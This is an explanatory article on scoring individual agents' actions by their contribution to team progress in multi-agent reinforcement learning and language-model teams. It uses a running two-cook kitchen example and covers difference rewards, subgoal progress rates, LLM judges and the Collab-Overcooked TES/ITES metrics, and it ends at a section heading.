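# Scoring individual agent actions by their contribution to team progress

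## What it means to score one action in a team

An action score is a number that measures how much one agent's action contributed to a task that several agents share. Researchers compute such scores for teams of robots, for simulated players in cooperative games and, since about 2025, for teams of language models that exchange messages and call tools. These scores are needed because the outcome of a shared task doesn't show what each action contributed. If a team of cooks delivers a soup on time, for example, nobody can tell from the delivery alone which of their movements helped. Researchers call the general problem of dividing responsibility for a shared result among the agents, and among each agent's successive actions, credit assignment.

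### Two cooks and a counter

Ana and Ben have to deliver one tomato soup. Ana has the tomatoes and the chopping board, Ben has the pot and the serving hatch, and anything that passes between them has to go over the counter in the middle. The recipe has six steps. Ana takes a tomato, chops it and puts it on the counter; Ben picks it up, cooks it and delivers the soup. In every round Ana acts first, then Ben. (The kitchen is a cut-down version of the one that Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Collab-Overcooked*, built to test pairs of language models.) One evening goes like this:

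| Round | Ana | Ben | Recipe steps done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | takes a tomato | reaches for the counter, which is empty | 1 of 6 |
| 2 | chops the tomato | waits | 2 of 6 |
| 3 | puts the tomato on the counter | picks it up | 4 of 6 |
| 4 | takes a second tomato | cooks the first one | 5 of 6 |
| 5 | waits | delivers the soup | 6 of 6 |

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. An *agent* is whoever acts, here a cook. The *state* is everything about the kitchen that affects what can happen next, including where the tomato is, who holds what, and how late it is. An *action* is what one agent does in one turn, including waiting. Whoever describes the system decides how much counts as a single action. For language-model teams, *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats a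 whole message as one action.

A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) defines it as a function that gives the probability of each action in each state. Ben's policy might be to pick up a chopped tomato whenever one is on the counter, and otherwise mostly to wait. A *trajectory* is the full record of the states and actions in a run, in order, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$. The table above is a trajectory with most of the state left out.

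A *reward* is a number that the agents receive as feedback. Ana and Ben have a *shared reward* because both receive 1 if the soup goes out before the kitchen closes and 0 if it doesn't. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) distinguishes a reward, which reflects the system at one moment, from a *utility*, which reflects the ultimate goal and may depend on the system's whole history. In this kitchen the only reward comes at the end and equals the utility. If the owner gave a point for every chopped tomato, the reward would no longer equal the utility, and Ana would gain a point by chopping a second tomato even if the soup didn't need it.

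### One reward for everybody

Suppose the kitchen closes after round 8. The soup is out in round 5, so both cooks get a reward of 1. Ana helped by putting the tomato on the counter. She also took a second tomato, which was redundant because the recipe needs only one, and Ben reached for an empty counter, which had no effect. The same reward follows all three actions, so a learner that simply repeats whatever came before a reward will do more of each. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes the problem in almost exactly these terms for simulated fire crews.

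A team reward can reinforce an action that works against the team's goal. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of two agents gathering resources on a grid. One agent sees a resource and walks away from it just as its partner collects another one elsewhere. Because the team's reward is positive, the first agent is encouraged to walk away again.

A shared reward never gives an agent a reason to work against the team, and over enough evenings, chance evens out. Ben reaches for the empty counter on good nights and bad ones, but no soup has ever gone out without a tomato crossing the counter, so the average rewards for the two actions eventually diverge. This can take a long time when many others are acting at once. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, measured the delay using a puzzle in which 168 agents each pick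 one night of the week to visit a bar, and a night is worth most when the bar is neither empty nor packed. Agents that all received the total reward did find the best arrangement, but when only one night counted they needed 1,250 weeks, five times as long as agents that were each scored on their own effect. When all seven nights counted equally, they needed 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long as the individually scored agents.

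*Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) compares this with stock options, which motivate people better in a small firm than in a large one, where employees can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

The same dilution happens over the course of a run. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, points to GRPO, a widely used training method that compares whole runs and gives every token in a run the same credit. If an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 of a run that lasts dozens of turns, the correct turns that follow get the same penalty as the wrong call.

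### Which cook, and which moment

Credit assignment is therefore two problems. The first is to work out which agent's action helped, such as which cook moved the soup along in round 3, when both of them acted. The second is to work out which of one agent's actions mattered, such as which of the five things Ana did. Agogino and Tumer (2004), in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, call these the structural and the temporal problem. Working out how much one football player contributed to a win is a structural problem, while working out which of your moves won a game of checkers is a temporal one. They also show that the temporal problem can be rewritten as a structural one by assigning a separate imaginary agent to each state that a single player can pass through. A method for dividing credit among teammates therefore has a counterpart for dividing it among moments.

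The two problems compound in a team. The textbook chapter *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Games* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes three robots trying to pick up apples. Two of them lift one together, the third fails to lift another that is too heavy for it, and all three receive a reward of +1. Neither the third robot's attempt nor the steps it took to reach the apple contributed to that reward.

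Scoring a single action requires identifying both the agent and the step, and for language-model teams the step seems to be harder to identify. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures and had experts mark, in each, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Language models then read the logs and tried to find that mistake. At best, they named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Part of that gap arises because a log has many more steps than agents. The models were also from early 2025, and today's would presumably do better.

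### Two ways to score an action

Nearly every method for scoring a single action descends from one of two comparisons.

A **before-and-after score** compares two moments of the run that actually took place. Let $P(s)$ be a progress measure, a function that gives how far the team has come in state $s$, from 0 for nothing done to 1 for task done. The score of the action at time $t$ is

$$B_t = P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t),$$

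progress just after the action minus progress just before it.

A **with-and-without score** compares the run that took place with one that did not. Let $U(\tau)$ be the team's result, and let $\tau^{-t}$ be the trajectory that would have followed if the agent had taken some default action at time $t$ instead, with everything earlier unchanged. The score is

$$W_t = U(\tau) - U(\tau^{-t}),$$

the result with the action minus the result without it.

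In round 3, Ana puts the chopped tomato on the counter. Progress here is the share of recipe steps done. Two of the six steps were complete before she acted and three after, so $B = 3/6 - 2/6 = 1/6$.

The with-and-without score here uses waiting as the default action and assumes that both cooks act sensibly afterwards. If Ana waits in round 3, she puts the tomato down in round 4, and Ben picks it up at once, cooks it in round 5 and delivers the soup in round 6. The kitchen closes after round 8, so the soup is in time whether or not she waits, and $W = 1 - 1 = 0$. If the kitchen closed at the end of round 5 instead, the delayed soup would be too late, and $W = 1 - 0 = 1$. Ana's action is the same in both cases, and its before-and-after score is 1/6 in both because it brings the soup one step closer. The with-and-without score measures whether the result depended on her acting in round 3, which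 varies with the closing time, Ben's actions and anything else that could make up for the delay.

Before-and-after scores add up to the progress made over the whole run, here exactly 1, because each action's "after" is the next action's "before". With-and-without scores need not add up to that progress. If closing time is round 5, the team must complete each of the six recipe steps on schedule to finish the soup, so each step scores 1 and the total is 6 for one soup. If closing time is round 8, the team can still finish after any one delay, so all six steps score 0.

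An action with a before-and-after score of zero may still have had an effect. Suppose only Ana knows the recipe (Collab-Overcooked has a rule like this), and she tells it to Ben before she starts. No recipe step is complete, so the before-and-after score is 0. If Ben would otherwise have done nothing, the with-and-without score is 1. A better progress measure might count Ben's knowing the recipe, and then the two scores would agree.

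Each score depends on something that isn't in the log. The before-and-after score needs a good progress measure, while the with-and-without score needs a run nobody observed and a decision about what "without" means. Waiting one turn is only one possible meaning. If Ana instead does nothing from round 3 onward, no soup ever goes out and her score is 1 whatever the closing time. Zhang warns that a different replacement action, or a different assumption about how everyone carries on, defines a different quantity, and that calling them all "credit" as if they were the same is a mistake.

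The with-and-without score was applied to teams first. Wolpert and colleagues introduced it in 1999 as the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would have been had he never existed. In 2001 Wolpert and Tumer placed it in a wider family of scores, each of which subtracts from the team's result a quantity that the agent's own action cannot affect. Such a score is now usually called a *difference reward* when an agent trains on it. Step-by-step evaluation of language-model teams is much more recent. In 2025 Sun and colleagues published a before-and-after score, the Incremental Trajectory Efficiency Score (ITES), which measures progress against a correct plan written in advance.

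### What people use the scores for

One use is to evaluate a team. A success rate can hide a great deal, since a team may succeed while one member does all the work. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, therefore start from the action that completed a task and work backwards, with a language model judging at each round which earlier actions made the later ones possible. Their measure is the share of all actions on that chain. (In Ana and Ben's kitchen it would be six turns out of ten.)

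Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four older models they tested, averaged 0.320, which they read as less than a third of all actions contributing. That reading is too harsh because failed tasks count as zero by definition, and the model failed 48% of them. Dividing by the success rate gives about 0.62 for the tasks it finished, and between 0.57 and 0.65 for the other three models. So when their teams succeed, these models waste about the same share of their effort, and most of the difference between their overall averages comes from their success rates. An evaluation can tolerate errors in scoring individual actions if they average out, but its averages need to be comparable across teams.

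Someone looking for wasted steps in a particular run needs nearly the opposite. Averages don't help, because each step must be judged correctly, and whether a step scores zero matters more than how far above zero it scores. The reason for a zero also matters. With closing time at round 8, each of the six recipe steps has a with-and-without score of 0, but an engineer who removed every step that scored 0 would end up with no soup.

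A score used for training has different requirements, because the agents will change their behavior to raise it. Agogino and Tumer name two. The score must be aligned with the team's goal, so that an agent cannot raise its own score while lowering the team's result, and it must be learnable, meaning that it depends mainly on the agent's own actions. A shared reward is aligned but hard to learn from. The opposite failure occurred in the bar puzzle when Wolpert and colleagues split each night's reward equally among the agents who came. Each agent had its own score, but the team's total got worse as the agents learned.

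Chen and colleagues show that scoring a message by deleting it and letting the rest of the team continue introduces an error, because the deletion itself disturbs the agents downstream. This error shifts the score of every message that could have been sent at that point by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same and the scores can still be used to choose the best one. But the shift differs from one point in the run to another, so it distorts comparisons between Ana and Ben.

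Training on individual scores can improve a team's results. Moghaddasi trained eight simulated fire crews with the same learning algorithm under different rewards. With a shared reward, the crews had a burn score (roughly, how much of the map burned and for how long) of 26.6%. When each crew's reward was instead the difference its own firefighting made in that step, the score fell to 20.9%.

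## Choosing a measure of progress

A before-and-after score is only as good as the progress measure it uses. In Ana and Ben's kitchen, the measure was the share of recipe steps done, which was easy to choose because the recipe already existed. Most tasks don't come with a list of steps. For those, an evaluator can write subgoals and count how many are done, estimate the team's chance of success, ask a language model how far along the team is, or look at how an action helps teammates instead of measuring progress on the task.

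### Counting subgoals

Several later benchmarks borrow their subgoal count from Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, who assembled 1,013 problems for single language-model agents, from household chores in a text world to online shopping. They split each goal by hand into $K$ subgoals. For "clean an egg and put it in the microwave" these are opening the fridge, taking the egg, cleaning it in the sink and putting it in the microwave. A matching function $f(s_i, g_k)$ returns 1 if state $s_i$ fits subgoal $g_k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and the progress rate after step $t$ is

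$$r_t = \max_{0 \le i \le t} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i, g_k),$$

the best match the agent has reached at any point so far. Opening the fridge takes it from 0 to 0.25. Where the goal is something an evaluator can compare directly with the current state, such as a finished spreadsheet, a graded similarity replaces the subgoals and the steps get much finer. In one run a single formula moved progress from 0.47 to 0.49.

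Because the rate uses the maximum, it never falls, even when an action undoes earlier work. Suppose that Ben picks up the chopped tomato in round 3, bringing the team to 4 of 6, and drops it in the bin in round 4. The best match so far is still 4/6, so the accident scores 0, the same as waiting. The cooks now have to take, chop, put down and pick up another tomato, and those four steps also score 0 because they only bring the team back to where it had been. If progress could fall, the accident would score −4/6 and each repair step +1/6. In both versions, the scores add up to 1 by the time the soup is finished. The version that never falls suits an evaluator who wants to know how far a team got, but not one who wants to know which agent set it back.

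A subgoal list also measures progress along only one route. Ma and colleagues rewrote about 5% of their problems so that each had a single sequence of subgoals. Agents may take detours between subgoals, but if a task has two good routes, a list written for one would undercount the progress of a team that took the other.

How many steps the list of subgoals leaves out depends on who wrote it. *SkillGen* (Ding, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same household environment and gives the example of heating an apple and putting it on the countertop. Its three subgoals are taking the apple, heating it and putting it down, worth a third each. Going to the microwave and opening it are necessary but score nothing, whereas opening the fridge earned a quarter of the score in the egg task. *SkillGen* addresses this by treating each gain as a delayed reward and passing part of it back to earlier actions.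 It does so with temporal-difference learning, a standard technique that moves the estimated worth of each action toward the reward that follows plus the estimated worth of the next action. This gives the microwave steps some credit, but the method needs many runs to learn from.

Gains in information are harder to list as milestones. *AgentQuest* (Gioacchini, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) also uses milestones, and it allows progress to decrease in tasks that call for it. In one task, Mastermind, the agent guesses a four-digit code and learns after each guess how many digits are right and how many are right but misplaced. Progress is the share of digits in the correct position. If the code is 5618, guessing 2318 gives 0.5. If the agent then guesses 1234, progress drops to 0 and the guess scores −0.5, even though the reply may be what the agent needed to rule out other codes.

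Gioacchini and colleagues pair the progress rate with a repetition rate,

$$RR_t = \frac{t - |A_t|}{T - 1},$$

where $|A_t|$ is the number of distinct actions so far and $T$ the number of steps in the run. Two actions count as the same if they are more alike than a threshold the evaluator sets. Read together, the two rates can locate a fault. A GPT-4 agent playing Mastermind hardly repeated itself for 22 steps and got about 55% of the digits into place, then began making the same guesses again and stalled. After a change to the agent removed the repetition, its success rate rose from 47% to 60%. (With 15 games, that is two more wins.) On riddles that the agent had to solve by asking yes-or-no questions, though, the repetition rate reached 81%, and early in the run the near-repeats were helping, because small variations on a question led somewhere. A high repetition rate is a reason to look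 at a step, and no more than that.

Later versions match subgoals less strictly. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) write each subgoal as a note in plain language, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". A language model reads the log several times, and a majority vote decides whether the note is met. To compute MaxProgressRate@k, they run each task $k$ times, keep the highest final progress and average over tasks. If three attempts at the soup end at 2/6, 5/6 and 4/6, the result is 5/6, where a plain success rate would be 0. This measures a team's best attempt, but it can't score individual actions because it keeps only that attempt's final progress.

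Progress per turn is the average gain over the run, or final progress divided by the number of turns. The area under the progress curve weights each gain roughly by the number of turns remaining, so earlier gains count more. Chong and colleagues recommend the area for searches, where finding the right room early makes later work easier, and progress per turn for jobs like booking a flight and a hotel, where the order doesn't matter. The area assumes that nobody can undo a milestone, but the earlier example of Ben and the bin shows that this can happen.

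All of these benchmarks test one agent at a time. For a team, somebody also has to decide whose milestone it was. In Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, a language model watches the run and records which agents contributed to each milestone. An agent's score is the number of milestones it contributed to, $n_j$, divided by the total $M$, and the team's score is the average over its $N$ members:

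$$\text{KPI} = \frac{1}{NM} \sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j.$$

Ana did three of the six recipe steps and Ben did the other three, so each gets 0.5. The team's score is their average, also 0.5, even though they finished the soup without help. When each milestone has exactly one contributor, the average for a team of $N$ agents cannot exceed $1/N$, so a team of five specialists who divide a job perfectly gets at most 0.2. The individual scores are useful for comparing members of one team, but the average mostly measures how much they work on the same things.

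Shu and colleagues avoid this by counting checkpoints for the whole team, such as "3 of 5 logs collected" or "all alive". The second is already met before anyone moves, so a team can start above zero and then lose progress. Gemini 3 Flash reached 71.5% of checkpoints on average and completed 52% of tasks. Since a completed task counts as 100%, it must have averaged about 41% of checkpoints in the tasks it failed. The same arithmetic gives about 42% for GPT-5 Mini, which completed 36% of tasks, so the two models got about equally far in the tasks they failed.

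### The chance of success from here

Opening the microwave is useful because it makes a hot apple more likely, and a success probability captures this directly. For a state $s$ and a joint policy $\pi$, meaning the policies of all the agents together,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \Pr(\text{the task succeeds} \mid \text{the team is in } s \text{ and continues with } \pi).$$

The probability that the team succeeds from state $s$ is a value function, the reinforcement learning term for expected future reward, in the special case where the only reward is 1 for success. An evaluator can estimate it by running the team from $s$ many times and counting the successes, or by training a critic, a model that predicts the result. Counting takes many runs to be precise. Even a hundred runs from a state with an even chance of success give a standard error of five percentage points, which is more than many single actions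 change the probability of success.

The measure doesn't require a list of subgoals and can rise or fall by any amount. It accounts for preparation, sharing information (such as Ana telling Ben the recipe) and harm without special rules for them.

The success probability of a state depends on how the agents act afterwards, so the state alone does not determine it. For example, suppose that in round 3 the chopped tomato is on the counter and the kitchen closes after round 8. Ben still has to pick it up, cook it and deliver the soup, so he must pick it up by round 6, which gives him four chances. If he notices the tomato with probability $q$ in each round and makes no mistakes afterwards, the soup goes out with probability $1 - (1-q)^4$. For this same state, that probability is 1 if he always notices, 0.94 if he notices half the time, 0.34 if he notices one time in ten, and 0 if he never looks.

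Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, ran something close to this experiment in Overcooked, a cooking game used to study teamwork. A scripted cook kept putting onions on a counter for its partner, which was one of four agents that other groups had trained to work with unfamiliar partners. Over 50 runs, teams averaged 36 points with the agent COLE, 43 with MEP, and 0 with HSP or FCP. HSP and FCP can cook in that kitchen, since they scored 120 and 60 when paired with copies of themselves, but they never picked up an onion that the scripted cook offered. An evaluator who estimated the onions' value by assuming COLE was the partner would therefore have been wrong about their value when the partner was HSP.

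The score also depends on what the acting agent was likely to do anyway. If Ana's policy is to always put a chopped tomato on the counter, the success probability just before she does it already includes her doing it, and her action scores exactly 0. If she instead puts it down with probability 1/2 in each round, and Ben collects it at once, the probability before she acts is $1 - (1/2)^4 = 15/16$, and the action scores 1/16. A reliable cook thus scores lower than a slow one for the same movement. This makes sense if the score is meant to show which choices a learner should make more often, but it makes little sense if the score is meant to show who did the work. One solution is to calculate the success probabilities with a separate, fixed policy continuing the task, as process advantage verifiers do (trained models that score steps of reasoning by the change in success probability).

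### Asking a language model

Many tasks have no subgoal list and no way to restore the team to an earlier state. A language model can still read the log and estimate how much progress the team had made, and the main question is when to ask for that estimate.

In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026; a different group from AgentBoard's) had agents estimate their own progress in WebShop, a simulated shop where an agent must find and buy an item that fits a description. Before every action, the agent gave its progress as a percentage with a short reason, then used the estimate to choose what to do. This lowered the share of tasks completed from 57.4% to 53.5% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1.

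They then had each model review its own successful runs from a separate training set and, knowing how each run ended, annotate the progress at each step. With two of these annotated runs as examples in the prompt, the same models reached 59.6% and 47.3%. In one pair of runs, the agent without examples mistook an available color option for one it had already selected and estimated its progress at 80%, while the agent with examples estimated 45%.

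Part of this gain does not come from judging progress. When the researchers kept the example runs but replaced the annotations with random percentages and invented reasons, the models still reached 57.8% and 45.3%. The original annotations therefore add about two points for each model. The experiment also measures whether the estimates help an agent act, not whether they are correct. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no correct values to compare the estimates with.

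What they could check was whether estimates separate runs that will succeed from runs that will fail. For three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the average gap in estimated progress between the two kinds of run was:

| Model size | Estimates made during the run | Estimates made after the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1.9 points | 6.4 points |
| 3B | 1.1 points | 31.6 points |
| 7B | 0.0 points | 19.3 points |

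The left-hand column shows that the 7B model's live estimates barely changed in nearly all of its runs, so subtracting one estimate from the next would have given almost every action a score of zero. The results in the right-hand column look better than they should. Those estimates come from models with additional training in judging progress, and the prompt included how the run had ended, asked for a final value near 100 if it had succeeded, and said that values should generally not decrease. Any gap between successes and failures is therefore partly a result of the prompt.

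Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, made a cleaner comparison using six models that answer a yes-or-no question with a probability. For the same model, action and question, they varied only whether the judge received the run up to that action or the whole run, with the outcome label hidden. The actions came from household tasks in which one step has to precede another, such as heating a mug before putting it on a table. JEV, a closed model, gave an average probability of 0.41 that an action had helped when it received only the run up to that action, and 0.59 when it received the whole run. The other five models' averages also rose when they received the whole run.

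All of those actions came from successful runs, so a judge could have given them higher scores just because it saw that the run succeeded. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether a judge that sees the whole run can tell useful actions from useless ones, and found that it depends on how the question is worded. In 462 runs, they labeled the actions that achieved a subgoal and those that changed nothing. Asked whether the task would succeed after the action, JEV gave the two groups 0.63 and 0.58. Asked whether the action had helped achieve the goal, it gave them 0.66 and 0.30. The first question fails because its answer is the same at every step for a judge that knows the outcome. A judge should therefore estimate the probability of success from the log up to that action, while the outcome is still unknown, and judge contribution from the whole log.

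*Critic Experience Bank (2026)* describes a way to use some of that hindsight during a live run. One model scores each proposed action before the agent takes it. After the run, a second model labels the steps as productive or unproductive, and the first can look up these labels when scoring actions in similar situations later.

The evidence from WebShop and the household tasks concerns single agents. For teams, Shu and colleagues ran a small check on their backward-tracing judge. A human annotator agreed with it on 69 of 84 actions (82%), about as often as a second language model did. The annotator and the second model both followed a generous rule that counted even marginal help. This level of agreement is good enough for averaging the judge's scores over many actions, but its score for any single action is unreliable.

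Judges also tend to make their errors with high confidence. An agent trained by Ma and colleagues was told to buy a dress shirt, mistook a Henley T-shirt for one, and rated its progress at 100%. An evaluation can also measure the wrong thing. Zhu and colleagues had a language model rate how well teams communicated and planned. In a Minecraft building task, Llama-3.1-70B received a coordination score of 75.0 but a task score of only 0.21, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.4 for coordination and 6.12 on the task.

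### Watching the teammates instead

Two recent measures are based on what an action does for the other agents. Neither requires a reward or an estimate of how much of the task is complete.

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) starts with an example in which two players must both reach a target, and the first can step on a key that unlocks a path for the second. Before the first player steps on the key, the second player's policy is split between going down and going left in the hope that the lock will open. Afterwards, it strongly favors left. The first player's action has made the second player more certain of what to do, and the paper proposes to score that increase in certainty.

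The certainty of agent $j$ in state $s$ is

$$C_j(s) = \log |\mathcal{A}_j| - H\big(\pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}_j|$ is the number of actions open to it and $H = -\sum_a \pi_j(a \mid s) \log \pi_j(a \mid s)$ is the entropy of its policy, which is 0 when the agent is sure to take one particular action and largest when all are equally likely. An action's score is the change it causes in the summed certainty of the teammates. When agents move simultaneously, the method processes their moves one at a time in a random order and counts only the effect on those still to move. Averaging over orders and over the run gives each agent its *Intended Cooperation Value*. The averaging comes from the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint payoff according to what each player adds. A second version measures alignment. It puts one agent in another's position, compares what the two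 would do there, and scores an action by how much more similar their choices become.

If Ben waits three times out of four when the counter is empty and reaches for it the rest of the time, his policy has an entropy of 0.81 bits. A tomato on the counter makes him certain to pick it up, which reduces the entropy to 0, so Ana's action of putting it there scores 0.81 bits. If Ben always waited at an empty counter, he would be equally certain before and after, and the same action would score 0. The score requires Ben's probabilities for every possible action, which are easy to get from a trained game-player but hard to get from a language model that can write any message.

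Selmonaj and colleagues tested whether certainty tracks success by comparing it with the agents' learned value functions in three games. The two rose together in a foraging game where agents must surround the same apple before they can pick it up. When one agent moved into position below the apple, the others became more certain where to go and everyone's expected reward rose. In a game of tag, prey became more certain as predators closed in, because they could only flee, but their expected reward fell. Predators did better by keeping their teammates' options open. In simulated football, teammates made the player with the ball more certain just before one goal, but over 50 matches neither teammates nor opponents had a noticeable average effect on that player's certainty. The comparisons rest on plotted curves and averages rather than a measured correlation, and they show that someone who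 knows the game has to decide whether certainty is good.

Biswas and colleagues propose a measure called *constructive interdependence*. They describe each action by its effects and by the preconditions that must hold before an agent can take it. Two actions by different agents are interdependent if the effects of the earlier one are among the preconditions of the later one. For example, when one cook puts an onion on the counter, "onion on counter" becomes true, and another cook can't pick the onion up unless it is. The pair is constructive if the onion ends up where the goal needs it, the giver doesn't get it back in the same state, and the receiver hasn't held it in that state before. The last two conditions rule out passing the onion in circles. The measure needs a symbolic description of the game and counts only whole handovers.

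Thirty-six people, five of them in a pilot, played with the same four trained agents in two kitchens. In the first, players must pass things to each other to make soup, while in the second either player can make it alone. The correlation between points and constructive handovers was 0.81 in the first kitchen and 0.19 in the second, where teams with COLE earned 76 points with fewer than two constructive handovers on average. People kept offering handovers in the second kitchen, but the agents failed to take up between 70% and 98% of them, compared with around 40% in the first.

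Biswas and colleagues conclude that points alone can't show whether a team cooperates, and the figures support this. The figures are also evidence against using handovers to measure progress, since a team could earn plenty of points with hardly any handovers in the kitchen where they were optional. Counting handovers also gives no credit for work a cook finishes alone, such as delivering the soup, or for staying out of a teammate's way.

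### One tomato, three scores

The table gives three of the scores for Ana's action in round 3, in each of three versions of the kitchen. In all three versions Ana dawdles, putting the tomato down with probability 1/2 in each round. In the first two, Ben collects it at once.

| Situation | Share of recipe steps | Success probability | Constructive handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen closes after round 8 | 1/6 | 1/16 | 1 |
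| Kitchen closes after round 5 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Ben never looks at the counter | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

The recipe count is the same in every row, including the last, where the tomato rots on the counter. Of the three measures, only the success probability changes with the closing time. The handover count distinguishes a used tomato from an ignored one, but an evaluator can't record it until Ben has acted and the soup has been served.

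For a task that many teams will repeat, with known steps and little need for exploration, few measures work better than a subgoal count. Once someone has written the list of subgoals, the count takes little effort to compute, doesn't depend on which agents are on the team, and can be checked by anyone. If the evaluator is looking for mistakes, the count should be able to fall as well as rise. The list also needs entries for messages and preparation, or those actions will all look like waste. Sun and colleagues go further and write out a whole correct plan.

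Success probability is the better choice when only the final result matters, the evaluator can re-run the task, and it is known which team will continue it. It works much better in a simulator than on a customer's live database. When a task is too open-ended for a checklist and impossible to re-run, a language model is often the only judge available. The evaluator should give the model the finished log, ask whether the action helped rather than whether the team will succeed, and have a person check a sample of the answers.

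The teammate measures suit a different kind of question, such as whether Ana's absence would affect Ben. Handovers are easier to interpret than certainty, provided someone can specify what each action requires and changes. Certainty is worth trying when there is no reward and the agents' action probabilities are available, in games where hesitation hurts performance.

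## Scoring each action against a reference plan

Collab-Overcooked avoids the gaps in a subgoal list by using a plan that lists every action of a correct run. An evaluator can then compare each of a cook's actions with the next one in the plan, without re-runs or a language-model judge. However, somebody has to write the plan, and a good action that isn't in it counts as a mistake.

### The divided kitchen

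Sun and colleagues started from an open-source version of Overcooked and split its kitchen so that the two cooks have to work together. Alice, the assistant, can reach the ingredients, the clean dishes, a chopping board and a blender. Bob, the chef, can reach a pot, an oven and the delivery window. They share only the counter. Only Bob has the recipe, so Alice depends on him to know what to do.

Both cooks are language models, normally two copies of the same one. When Bob needs something from Alice's side, he writes a request listing the exact actions he wants, such as picking up an apple from the dispenser and placing it on the counter. He also adds a message in plain English. Because the request lists exact actions, a program can score it. A rule-based checker rejects impossible actions and returns an error message so the model can try again.

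The benchmark has 30 dishes, five at each of six levels. A dish's level depends on the minimum number of actions the assistant must perform for the chef. This minimum is 2 at level 1 (a boiled egg), 5, 7, 9 and 12 at levels 2 to 5, and 17 at level 6 (a potato, carrot and onion patty). Dishes at the same level share a workflow but use different ingredients, so a model's familiarity with a particular food matters less. A team has 1.5 times the shortest possible time to deliver a dish.

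For each dish, Sun and colleagues wrote one or more reference trajectories by hand. Each consists of two lists, one per cook, and uses as few actions as possible. The reference for baked pumpkin soup, a level 3 dish, looks like this:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | picks up a pumpkin | picks up the slices from the counter |
| 2 | puts it on the chopping board | puts them in the oven |
| 3 | cuts it | bakes them |
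| 4 | picks up the slices | picks up the baked slices |
| 5 | puts them on the counter | puts them in the pot |
| 6 | picks up a dish | cooks them |
| 7 | puts the dish on the counter | picks up the dish from the counter |
| 8 | | fills the dish |
| 9 | | delivers the soup |

Bob can't begin until Alice has reached row 5, so the rows don't line up in time. The models have to work out most of these 16 actions themselves because Bob's recipe has only four steps.

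### How closely a cook has followed the plan

The Trajectory Efficiency Score (TES) compares everything one cook has done so far with that cook's list in the reference:

$$\text{TES}(h_k) = \max_j \frac{(1+\beta^2)\, D^j(h_k)}{m_k^j + \beta^2 n_k}.$$

Here $h_k$ is the history of cook $k$, the sequence of actions the cook has taken, and $n_k$ is its length. The index $j$ runs over the references for the dish, and $m_k^j$ is the number of actions reference $j$ contains for this cook. $D^j(h_k)$ is the number of reference actions that count as matched. The constant $\beta$ controls how much extra actions lower the score, and Sun and colleagues set it to 0.95.

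If the reference is $g_1, g_2, \ldots, g_m$, then $D$ is the largest $d$ for which $g_1, g_2, \ldots, g_d$ all appear in the history in that order. Other actions may come between them, but no reference action can be skipped. For example, if the cook has never done the fourth action, the fifth can't count.

The fraction combines $D/m$, the share of the plan that the cook has completed, with $D/n$, the share of the cook's own actions that belonged to the plan. TES is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is low, with weights 1 and $\beta^2$. A cook gets a TES of 1 only by completing the plan with no extra actions. With $\beta = 0$, the score would be just $D/m$, and extra actions would not lower it.

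The score for a single action is the Incremental Trajectory Efficiency Score (ITES), the change in TES when that action joins the history:

$$\text{ITES}(a, h_k) = \text{TES}(h_k \cup a) - \text{TES}(h_k).$$

An action has advanced the task if its score is above zero; otherwise it was redundant, premature or wrong. Unlike the before-and-after scores in Ana and Ben's kitchen, ITES measures progress from a cook's list of past actions, not from the state of the kitchen.

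### Tofu and an egg

Sun and colleagues illustrate the matching rule with a plan of five actions. Alice should pick up tofu, put it on the chopping board, cut it, pick up the chopped tofu and put it on the counter. She gets the first three right, then picks up an egg and puts that on the counter instead.

With $\beta^2 = 0.9025$, her TES after three actions is $1.9025 \times 3 / (5 + 0.9025 \times 3) = 0.741$. Picking up the egg leaves the numerator as it was and raises the denominator from 7.71 to 8.61, so TES falls to 0.663. The whole run comes out as follows:

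| Alice's action | Matched so far | TES | ITES |
|---|---|---|---|
| picks up tofu | 1 | 0.322 | +0.322 |
| puts it on the chopping board | 2 | 0.559 | +0.237 |
| cuts it | 3 | 0.741 | +0.181 |
| picks up an egg | 3 | 0.663 | −0.078 |
| puts the egg on the counter | 3 | 0.600 | −0.063 |

ROUGE-L, a standard measure of text similarity, gives the same run 0.8. It finds the longest series of items that appears in both lists in the same order, allowing gaps in either list. It can therefore match the fifth action even though the fourth is missing, because the game uses the same command to put tofu or an egg on the counter. That makes four matches out of five. TES counts only the unbroken run of matches from the start, which is three out of five, so it gives 0.6.

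### Why only the sign is usable

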